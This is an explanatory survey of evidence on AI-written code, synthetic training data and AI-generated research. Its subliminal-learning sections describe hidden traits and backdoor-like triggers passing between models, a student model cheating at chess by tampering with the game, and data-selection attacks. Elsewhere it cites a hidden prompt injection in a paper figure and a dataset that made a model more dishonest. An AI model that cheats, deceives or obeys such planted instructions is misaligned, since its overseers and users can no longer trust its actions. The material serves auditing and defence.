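The security results conflict, perhaps because the studies looked at different code. Mao and colleagues' sample came mostly from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and someone had chosen each piece and credited it to AI. Xia and Miller's came from agents that make whole changes. Mao and colleagues' results also varied by programming language, with high-risk alerts more common in AI-written code for C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby but less common for C++, Java and Python.

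Findings on later maintenance are more consistent. Mao and colleagues found little difference in the first week after a commit, but by 30 and 90 days files with AI-written code had received more edits and slightly more fixes. This fits the best evidence that AI-written code is faultier, which is Xia and Miller's finding that after 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans.

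### How measurement changes the result

Rahman and colleagues used an invented repository of 100 human pull requests to illustrate one difficulty in measuring how much code changes. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever touches. The share of human code that soon changes is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. Both figures are correct, but the count by lines seems more relevant to an inheriting team, which has to maintain all the code. In the real data, the 17% difference was no longer statistically significant when every line counted equally.

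The same researchers later tested how much such choices matter by analysing one set of code in 88 ways (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*). For assistants that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot, 24 of 44 analyses found that AI-written code lasted longer before somebody changed it, and only one found the reverse. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. A single pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines, so including or excluding it could reverse the result.

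The treatment of uncertainty mattered even more. Lines in the same repository tend to change together, for instance when somebody reformats a whole file, so an analysis that treats them as unrelated has far less information than it appears to. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when they treated lines as unrelated, but in only three when they accounted for the connection. They found no difference within the 31 repositories that contained both kinds of code, but they could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more.

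Xia and Miller allowed for this connection, but their finding on corrections depends on how they decided which later commits were fixes. They relied mainly on rules about words in the commit message, and used a language model for unclear cases. Such rules can misclassify commits. For example, one commit in Rahman and colleagues' data began with "fix:" but only tidied code style so that an automated check would pass. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, agents' code needed 32% fewer corrections if keyword rules took priority and 37% more if language models classified the commits. Neither difference was statistically significant.

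Xia and Miller used different repositories and a later period, so this doesn't refute their result. But their 49% figure is uncertain even on their own data, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 112%. A small increase in bug fixes seems more likely than not, and a large one is still possible.

Individual repositories also vary widely around the averages. In wandb/weave, later commits changed 17% of the lines written by supervised assistants and 93% of those written by humans. In lyqht/mini-qr, they changed 73% of the assistants' lines and 1% of the human lines. Both samples of AI-written code were small, but the hospital team could easily have inherited a project like either one.

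### Mistakes that commits don't show

All of these studies miss errors that a programmer or model corrects before committing. Leith's transcripts of Extractor, the tool that Claude wrote entirely, show some of them. On 15 of 105 occasions when Claude wrote code and ran tests (14.3%), a test exposed a real mistake, which Claude then fixed. Leith excluded occasions when Claude broke the code on purpose to see whether a test would fail. Only four of the 15 mistakes were in the program itself, while eight were in new tests and three were failures to update something, usually an old test, after a correct change.

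The 14.3% excludes mistakes that the tests missed, so it doesn't estimate the faults a successor would inherit. There is no comparable figure for humans, because hardly anyone records the mistakes programmers fix before they commit code.

The transcripts also show errors in Claude's explanations, which occurred at least once in more than a fifth of its responses. When a user couldn't find a file, Claude said it was in Claude's own working environment, not on the user's machine. Soon afterwards, Claude looked for the file there and got the same error. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed. A reader of the whole transcript could notice the contradiction, but if a model puts an explanation like this in a code comment or commit message, the people who inherit the code may see only the explanation.

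### Laboratory tests

Laboratory tests are better at isolating what a model does, because researchers know who or what wrote each sample. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared almost 800,000 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. In each pair, a person wrote one function and a model wrote the other from the first one's name, inputs and description. The models' functions were about half as long and had about half as many branches. Their faults included more unused inputs and boilerplate, while the human faults were typical of mature codebases.

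Mao and colleagues found much smaller structural differences in real repositories. They suggest that developers edit a model's output, or ask for several revisions, until it fits the surrounding code. By the time somebody inherits AI-written code, it may therefore be less distinctive than it is in laboratory studies.

Security tests on raw AI output are useful for choosing a model or deciding how strictly to review its work, but they can't supply a fault rate for code that has already been reviewed. An early test by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, found critical vulnerabilities in about 40% of AI-generated code for security-sensitive tasks. In Liu and colleagues' own study, only 1.7% of commits introduced a security fault. The gap doesn't show that review caught the rest, because most commits have little to do with security. Veracode, which sells security testing,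 also publishes tests of AI-generated code and has a commercial interest in alarming results.

### Packages that do not exist

Invented packages are probably the clearest example of a fault peculiar to generated code. A package is ready-made code that a program downloads from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that nobody has published. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that this can stop a program from building, and that attackers can collect the names popular models often invent and publish malicious packages under them. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

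AI models still invent package names, though some do so less often than earlier models did. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a test of 16 models from 2024 found that invented packages averaged 5.2% of package references for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Five frontier models from 2026 had rates between 3.63% and 5.02%. All five invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could predict which names to register. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries have since removed.

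How often a model invents packages also depends on the task. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models named nonexistent packages in response to up to 10% of routine requests, but 40% to 73% of requests designed to cause this error.

When a team inherits a working system, the code should refer to few invented packages that still don't exist, because they couldn't have been installed. Any such references are probably in optional features or scripts that nobody runs. A package that didn't exist when the model named it but does now is more dangerous. Raj and Sahu's detector first checks whether a package exists, then examines its name and registry information for signs of danger. A team could also look closely at any package first released after the code began to use it.

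The check has to allow for packages whose import name differs from their install name. Python code imports the image library OpenCV as `cv2`, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. Early versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* counted such import names as packages, a mistake that would make a detector flag sound code.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would need reliable authorship labels for both agent and human code. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues checked 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributed to agents. Agents had written all the substantive code in 67% of them. Another 22% were mixed, 6% were human work and the rest were unclear. Their later study found signs of undeclared AI use in an estimated 5.5% of the supposedly human pull requests. That would shrink a measured difference only slightly, but some AI use leaves no sign,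 and the pull requests date from early 2025. A supposedly human sample from late 2026 would probably contain much more AI-written code. Using older code largely avoids this problem, but a project's standards and tools change over time, which makes older code harder to compare with newer code.

The two kinds of code should also come from the same projects and do similar jobs, because agents may get the easier tasks or the tedious ones that no one else wants. Researchers should report results by line and by pull request, allow for correlation between lines in the same repository, and have people check a sample of the commits classified as fixes. Rahman and colleagues recommend all of this in a ten-point checklist.

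Projects reject agents' pull requests more often than human ones, so the merged code is better than agents' code overall. This would be a serious flaw in a study of how well models write code. It matters less to a team inheriting code, because that code has usually been through the same selection.

A randomised trial would deal with most of these problems. A company could randomly assign similar tasks to be done with or without AI, hide the method from reviewers, and follow the resulting code for several years. None of the studies here did this.

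### Is origin a useful clue?

Supporters of the artifact view can reply that people write the same classes of fault. In Mao and colleagues' study, the two most common categories of scanner alert were the same for AI-written and human-written code. Both concerned code that had no effect, and together they made up 45% of the alerts in the AI-written code and 51% in the human-written code. A scanner finds an unused variable just as easily whoever wrote it, and checking for invented packages doesn't require knowing the author either.

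Origin could still help a team with limited time decide what to read first. Suppose a fifth of the hospital's code is AI-written, and that Xia and Miller's figures apply to it. The share of future bug-fix lines that fall in the AI-written fifth would be

(0.2 × 4.0) / (0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 2.7) ≈ 27%.

Reading a random fifth of the code would cover 20% of the faults. Even with perfect records of origin, the team would cover about seven percentage points more, and it would gain nothing if AI-written and human-written code are equally faulty.

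Ordinary project history may be a better guide. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent changes predicted whether someone would later modify the agents' code in it, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model given the code itself scored 0.70. The study predicted changes rather than faults, but any Git repository contains the data needed. Records of review may help too. Xia and Miller found that for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, its AI-written code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to its human-written code. This is only a correlation, and careless projects may have other problems.

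These averages are of little use for assessing Corbet's reason for recording origin, which is that someone may discover a flaw peculiar to one model. Most of the studies group many versions of a tool under one name, so a serious fault in a single version could fail to show up in the average.

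## Hidden problems in synthetic training data

The hospital team can run its inherited code to see whether it stops with an error, but it can't check 40,000 labelled notes that way. The obvious alternative is to read some of the notes and remove any that look wrong. This works fairly well when individual records are false. It works less well when a model wrote the records and left out rare cases, because every record may be correct and the gap shows only in the dataset as a whole. It may not work at all when a model picks up traits of the model that wrote its training data, which can happen even if the records are correct and have nothing to do with those traits.

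### Wrong records

If someone checks *n* randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of finding none is only about 5%. A sample of 300 notes with no errors would therefore suggest that fewer than 400 of the hospital's 40,000 labels (1%) are wrong. This limit applies only to the kinds of error the checker looked for.

Judging records one at a time can also lead people to choose the worse training dataset. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small language models rewrite web pages as maths problems with worked solutions. In a sample, every Qwen 3 text had a problem and a solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2 texts had a complete solution, so a reader would have chosen Qwen 3's. Yet across four kinds of rewriting, models trained on SmolLM2's texts scored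 an average of 16.55 on 12 benchmarks, while those trained on Qwen 3's scored 14.49.

Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. Out of 10,000 texts by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2's texts had 1,897 different openings. Incomplete solutions may do little harm in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, where a model learns language in general, but a wrong diagnosis on a patient's note is more serious.

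### How a dataset loses its rare cases

Suppose 1,000 real notes include 100 rare conditions with one note each. A model learns from them and writes 1,000 new notes, a second model learns only from those, and so on. Assume that each model writes about a condition with a probability equal to its share of the training data. The chance that none of the first 1,000 new notes concerns a given rare condition is

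(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

About 37 of the 100 conditions therefore disappear in the first round. They can't come back, because no later model is trained on notes about them. Some of the others get two or three notes by chance, which makes them less likely to disappear, so the losses slow down. The table also shows what happens if each model is instead trained on all the notes so far, including the real ones.

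| Rounds | Conditions lost if each model sees only the last round | Conditions lost if nobody deletes anything | Conditions left with only their original note if nobody deletes anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| 2 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| 5 | 73 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 84 | 0 | 5 |

In both cases, about a tenth of the notes still concern rare conditions on average, because the rare conditions that remain appear more often. Counting these notes would therefore not reveal that other rare conditions had disappeared. Real models may lose variety faster, since they tend to favour likely outputs.

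Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024. Models trained repeatedly on generated data forgot rare but valid events, as Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) recount in *SynthSentry*. *SynthSentry* also cites later work in which models kept writing fluently long after their factual accuracy began to fall, so a quick read of the output would have missed the decline.

In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the real data alongside the synthetic data prevents collapse. Myakala and colleagues object that this remedy requires someone to know which data is real. The objection seems too strong for a company that controls the whole process, because it only has to keep its older data, but it is fair for a team that inherits the result and can't tell whether anybody kept the originals.

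### Synthetic data that helps

Current evidence on pretraining is much more favourable to synthetic data than readers might expect from the phrase "model collapse". Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on about 21 billion tokens. Some were trained only on rewritten pages, and others on an even mixture of rewritten and original pages. The researchers compared the results with DCLM, the best ordinary web collection they tested, which scored 13.77.

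| Form of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every mixture beat the web collection, but only the maths problems clearly beat it on their own. Niklaus and colleagues also varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%. Every share they tested beat the web collection, and 60% to 80% worked best. Even rewritten versions of poor pages helped. A model trained half on these and half on good pages scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for one trained on good pages alone.

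This doesn't contradict the work on collapse, because each synthetic text came from a different real page, in a single round, so much of the web's variety survived. Part of the gain may come from text that resembles the benchmark questions, and scores on some common-sense tests fell. Still, the share of AI text in a corpus, such as the estimated 24% of web pages, is a poor guide to the corpus's value. Whether the AI text adds to real data or replaces it matters more.

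### SynthSentry

SynthSentry is Myakala and colleagues' tool for screening a corpus of unknown origin before anyone trains on it. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of phrases falls off from common to rare ones, and how far three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then compares these three numbers, *f*, with their average *μ* in human text from before generative AI became common:

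*s* = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)].

With only one measurement, *s* would be the number of standard deviations from the average. The matrix Σ extends this to three measurements and avoids counting the same deviation twice when two of them are correlated.

The evidence for the tool is still very limited. In the main test, Myakala and colleagues built 36 small corpora from eight clean sentences and six repetitive templates. The tool's score rose with the share of repetitive text (rank correlation 0.930), but vocabulary alone tracked that share more closely (0.969). They haven't yet tested the tool on text from several rounds of generation, where collapse would appear.

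They also found that removing suspicious text didn't help, because the contaminated corpus hadn't harmed learning in the first place. Once they removed 75% of the corpus, they were deleting the facts the model was supposed to learn.

False alarms are a particular concern for medical text, which is often repetitive whether a person or an AI wrote it. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean corpora, SynthSentry flagged 21% of the clean clinical ones. A threshold based on separate clean text lowered this to 4.4%, though the clinical text in this test also came from templates.

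The three language models need roughly 3,700 to 7,000 processor hours per billion tokens, which is impractical for a web crawl without faster hardware. They would need only 40 to 70 hours for the hospital's notes, which are about 256 tokens each. But SynthSentry would examine the notes, not their labels. The team could learn more by comparing how often each diagnosis appears in the dataset and in the hospital's own admissions.

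### Subliminal learning

AI developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, 2026) that the student can acquire traits that its training data never mentions. They called this subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
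2. They give it short lists of numbers, such as "192, 437, 362, 144, 711", and ask it to continue them.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, meaning that they train it a little further, without the instruction about owls. Then they ask for its favourite animal.

According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teacher models trained to behave badly on many subjects also passed on that behavior, even after researchers removed numbers with bad associations from the data.

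A short calculation explains part of this. Suppose the teacher began as a copy of the student and training then changed its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, its output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

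Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this. The argument requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, because unrelated models would have different matrices. It also doesn't show that the effect is large or directly cover a teacher that was instructed, rather than trained, to favour owls.

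Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for the signal in the numbers. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then generated random sequences using those frequencies. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the usual preference in a small model, Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in a larger one, OLMo-1B. In Pythia, then, much of the signal is an excess of certain numbers across thousands of answers, which a filter that judges one answer at a time cannot detect.

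### The paraphrase study

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. Another model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for how faithfully it kept the meaning. The researchers discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or less or contained a word linked to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

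In a second version, the sentences were hostile to the animal, and one called dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how much more often the students named the animal than students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
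| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

A second automated judge agreed with almost all of the accepted paraphrases, and the teacher had softened the insult in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases of hostile sentences. No human raters checked the paraphrases systematically, so very subtle differences in meaning may remain. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals. The teacher and student were always the same model, so the study doesn't show whether text filtered this strictly would affect a different model.

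### Does it depend on the fine-tuning method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from a common shortcut in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the model's original weights *W*₀ alone and trains a small addition:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *α* sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* limits its complexity. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,192. Nief and colleagues found that the preference transferred best at intermediate ranks, and not at all when they fine-tuned the whole model.

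In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the earlier comparison had used the same learning rate, or size of training step, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. With a suitable rate for each, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, so the effect isn't an artifact of LoRA.

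Another finding by Nief and colleagues has held up better. They fine-tuned a model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping the default instructions in place during training. The fine-tuned model then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same instructions, but in only 12.9% with no instructions. The rate before training was 8.9%. Feng and colleagues used the same default instructions in training and testing, so their reply doesn't test this finding.

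Both sides' results mean that nobody can certify a dataset as safe without knowing how it will be used. The same 25,800 sequences were almost harmless in one training run and changed the model's favourite animal in another. A team with a modest budget would probably use LoRA on tens of thousands of examples, which is also the more susceptible setting.

### Transfer between different models

Early studies suggested that number sequences pass on a trait only if the teacher and student are the same model. Tang and colleagues found that this is a matter of degree. They trained thousands of students on numbers from biased teachers and compared them with controls trained on numbers from unbiased teachers.

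| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and different order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

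Some effects were large even though the medians were small. One student model gained 61.1 points from a teacher with different initial weights and a different data order. But the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability declined.

Ordinary text can carry a preference between model families more easily. In an experiment known as phantom transfer, a teacher model that favors, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and the researchers remove every answer that refers to the country. Feng and colleagues report that the remaining text still contains faint traces of the preference, which people and models can often identify by reading it. Reading the data may therefore be most likely to reveal a trait when the trait passes most easily between families, and very unlikely to reveal it when the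 student is a copy of the teacher.

### More serious traits

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals are simple traits and that more complex ones needed further research, according to Nature Asia. In October, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) reported in *Beyond Owls* that some complex traits also transfer. One teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained only on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and never to prompts containing a man's name.

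A hidden rule like the second one is especially hard to test for, because the tester has to guess the trigger. But these two results may overstate the danger from an inherited file. Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens at each step, while a dataset normally contains only the text the teacher wrote. In a less alarming result that did use plain text, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

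### Audits for hidden traits

The easiest way to audit a dataset is to read it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 datasets that look like normal training data but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. They showed 64 datasets of varying difficulty to machine-learning researchers and asked them to predict a side effect. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading AI model was right 86% of the time.

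A team should therefore have both a person and a strong model read the data. The task would be harder for both in practice, because a real dataset doesn't come with a list of possible side effects to choose from. Ye and colleagues also mention a real case in which a business-skills dataset turned out to have made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the training records that caused it. For each record, a program calculates how training on it would change the model's weights, then compares that change with the one that would produce the behaviour, such as answering "dog". *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models, with three animals for each model. GradCos measures the angle between the two changes. GradCos-diff subtracts the average result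 for 16 other animals. EK-FAC also accounts for the model being more sensitive to some weight changes than others.

The results were inconsistent. In the model Qwen2.5-3B, the 30% of records that EK-FAC ranked highest were enough to produce the full preference for dogs, but the ranking was much less useful for elephants. In OLMo-3-7B, no method could reliably rank whole records for any trait except the preference for dogs. EK-FAC did better when it ranked individual tokens. Its more basic limitation is that the team has to know which trait it is looking for and must already have trained a model that shows it.

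Identifying the trait is difficult because the student may acquire one related to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher told to love emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for detecting hidden traits without first suspecting a particular one. It needs several datasets for different tasks, all generated by the same teacher model. The team fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and compares the changes to the weights. A skill such as arithmetic should change the weights a lot for some tasks and little for others, whereas a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should cause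 a similar change for every dataset.

Suppose three datasets move the model by 2, 8 and 5 units in the direction of a skill, and by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 in the direction of a trait. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1. But its variance is 6, while the trait's is only about 0.0067. Dividing each average by its variance gives 0.83 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the trait now stands out. Egan and colleagues do this for all directions at once, with the formula

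*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and *S* describes how the changes vary between datasets.

They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with ten kinds of data, including number sequences, lists of minerals and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine kinds and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. In the examples they show in detail, the preference disappeared and the model did its task as well as before. When they pushed the weights much further in the same direction, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor could identify the preference.

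This is the most promising of the audits, but so far it has only been shown to work for animal preferences in one model. The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait. A trait that appears only under certain conditions, like replying in French to women's names, might not be consistent enough for it to find. It also wouldn't suit the hospital team, which has only one dataset. Splitting the notes into ten parts wouldn't help, because every part would teach the same skill, and the skill would look as consistent as a trait.

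### When to identify the generator

A team that plans to fine-tune a language model on a synthetic dataset would probably benefit more from knowing which model generated the data than from another round of filtering. The team can then choose a student from an unrelated family, which usually made the transfer of traits much weaker in Tang and colleagues' experiments. It can also question the generator directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest, and may even be able to predict which traits are likely to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not pass to students, and that adding the teacher's characteristic pattern of internal activity to the original model did not produce these preferences either.

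A team needs to know the prompts used to generate a synthetic dataset as well as the model that generated it. Two datasets from the same model can carry different traits if, for example, the prompts for one told the model to love owls. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that both the teacher (the model that generates the data) and its prompts affect what a student (a model trained on that data) acquires. A team that knows only the teacher's name can still avoid using a related student, but it can't reproduce the teacher's behaviour to test it.

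The team should also ask which model selected the data. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, which starts from existing pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps the pairs in which an instruction to love owls would make a model favour the better answer more strongly. Training on these pairs can pass on the preference for owls even when people wrote all the answers, so a provenance record that correctly named every human author would not reveal the problem.

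Inspection is still the better way to find wrong labels and missing conditions, because even a good generator makes mistakes and the team can compare its output with the hospital's own records. Those are the main risks if the hospital trains a small forecasting model from scratch on its dataset, since that model would share no weights with whatever wrote the labels. If the team later wants to fine-tune a language model on the same notes, it should first try to find out what "labels reviewed" left out, or have a model it knows relabel the notes.

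## Checking research produced by AI

The hospital team's spreadsheet, which shows one forecasting method leading by three points, is a piece of research. Research tends to include references, proofs, scripts and conclusions, and some of these are much easier to check than others.

| Artifact | The obvious check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Look up the cited work | The work exists but doesn't support the claim |
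| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | The checked statement differs from the one in the paper |
| Analysis script | Run it again on the same data | The script faithfully repeats a bad analysis |
| Experimental conclusion | Read the full record or repeat the experiment | Choices that nobody wrote down produced the result |

### References to papers that don't exist

A language model asked for references may invent a paper or cite a real one with the wrong authors, year or journal. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats these as separate errors. The large counts of citation errors mostly concern invented papers.

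In May 2026 Maxim Topaz and colleagues published an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers as a letter to *The Lancet*. They looked up each reference's identifier, compared the record with the details in the paper, and searched scholarly databases for the title if the two disagreed. One in 2,828 papers from 2023 cited a work that didn't exist, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

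The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Other authors had already repeated some of the fake references, including in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

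Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, covered more fields with a different method. They took 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and searched for each title in several databases. Some real references always fail to match, because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore treated the failure rate from before language models as normal and counted only the excess. If *N* references appear in a month, a share *u* of them match nothing and the old share was *u*₀, the estimate is essentially

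*N*(*u* − *u*₀).

By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues, whose data end that month, estimated 146,932 invented references for all of 2025 across the four collections, assuming that the trend continued to December.

Both studies found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, but their estimates of how common the problem is differ. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in PubMed Central at about one reference in 370. Topaz and colleagues, who used the same archive, confirmed about one in 24,000 over their whole study period. Lower rates in 2023 explain only part of this gap. Topaz and colleagues excluded references without PubMed identifiers, and they estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated but not how many fabrications they had missed, as Practical Neurology notes.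 Their count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method can't identify individual fakes, and its estimate would be too high if ordinary matching failures had also become more common since 2022.

Publication is weak evidence that anyone looked up the references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that moderators at the preprint server arXiv missed 78.8% of the invented references submitted to it. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Most affected papers contain only a few invented references, scattered among real ones.

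### What citation checkers miss

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 bad ones, including real works with wrong details.

| Tool | Bad references found, out of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
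| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the real ones, so its flags were useless on these documents. This may be because it is intended for papers in one conference format. One document supplied 26 of the 33 bad references, so all of these rates could be quite different on another set of documents.

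RefChecker is still worth running. In a paper with 40 references, one of them bad, it would flag about 20 real references and almost certainly the bad one. Somebody would then have to look up 21 references instead of 40.

The number of flagged references in a paper also helps predict whether any of them are invented. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked flagged references by hand in papers from three language-technology conferences. Only 5% of papers with a single flag contained an invented reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Sakai and colleagues warn against assuming that an AI wrote an invented reference, since authors also copy faulty entries from Google Scholar and reference managers.

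An error in the database can cause a correct reference to be flagged. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references in computing education papers whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the PDF but garbled in the publisher's data. Anyone checking a flagged reference should therefore start from the PDF.

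Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real may be worse than guessing. *GhostCite* (2026) found that language models averaged 38% accuracy at this, where guessing would have scored 50%. A paper can also contain hidden instructions for a chatbot. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with a figure that included an instruction, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, for any AI reviewer to write a "balanced but ultimately good review". A journal published the paper and later retracted it.

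None of these checks shows that a real source supports the claim attached to it. Denny and colleagues recall a study from before chatbots which found that computing education authors sometimes misreported the conclusions of papers they cited. Somebody has to read the source to find this sort of error. An invented reference is a useful warning because it takes little effort to spot and suggests that nobody read the sources. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in papers they accepted, although the moderators weren't systematically checking references. If the hospital team finds an invented reference in a report it relies on, it has a good reason to examine the rest of that report more closely.

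### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

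OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors remained. Anyone who downloaded the collection on the first day has the faulty versions without the notices, so a team that inherits such a copy should compare it with the current one before reading any proofs.

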